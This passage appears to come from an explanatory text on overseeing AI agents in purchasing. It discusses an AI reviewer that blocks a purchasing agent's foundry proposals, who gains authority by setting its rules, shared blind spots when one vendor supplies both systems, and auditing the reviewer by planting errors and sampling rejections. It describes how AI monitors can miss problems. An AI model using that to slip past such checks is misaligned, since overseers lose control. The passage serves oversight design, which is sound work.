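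A reviewer that can block proposals has real authority over them, and so does whoever sets its rules. Suppose the reviewer is a second AI that rejects every foundry that delivered more than 5% of its orders late last year. The person who chose the 5% limit helps decide which foundries can win, perhaps without knowing anything about castings. If the company that supplied the purchasing agent also supplies the reviewer, its interests can affect both the proposal and the review, and the two systems are more likely to miss the same problems. The head of operations keeps more control if she sets the rules herself and buys the reviewer from a different developer.

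She also has to audit the reviewer. Suppose it stops 16 of the 20 bad decisions in the earlier example. The company is better off, but a 5% audit of all the decisions that went through now has only a 19% chance of including any of the four that remain. She would learn more quickly what the reviewer misses by planting errors, and she could sample the proposals it rejected to find good foundries it is keeping out.
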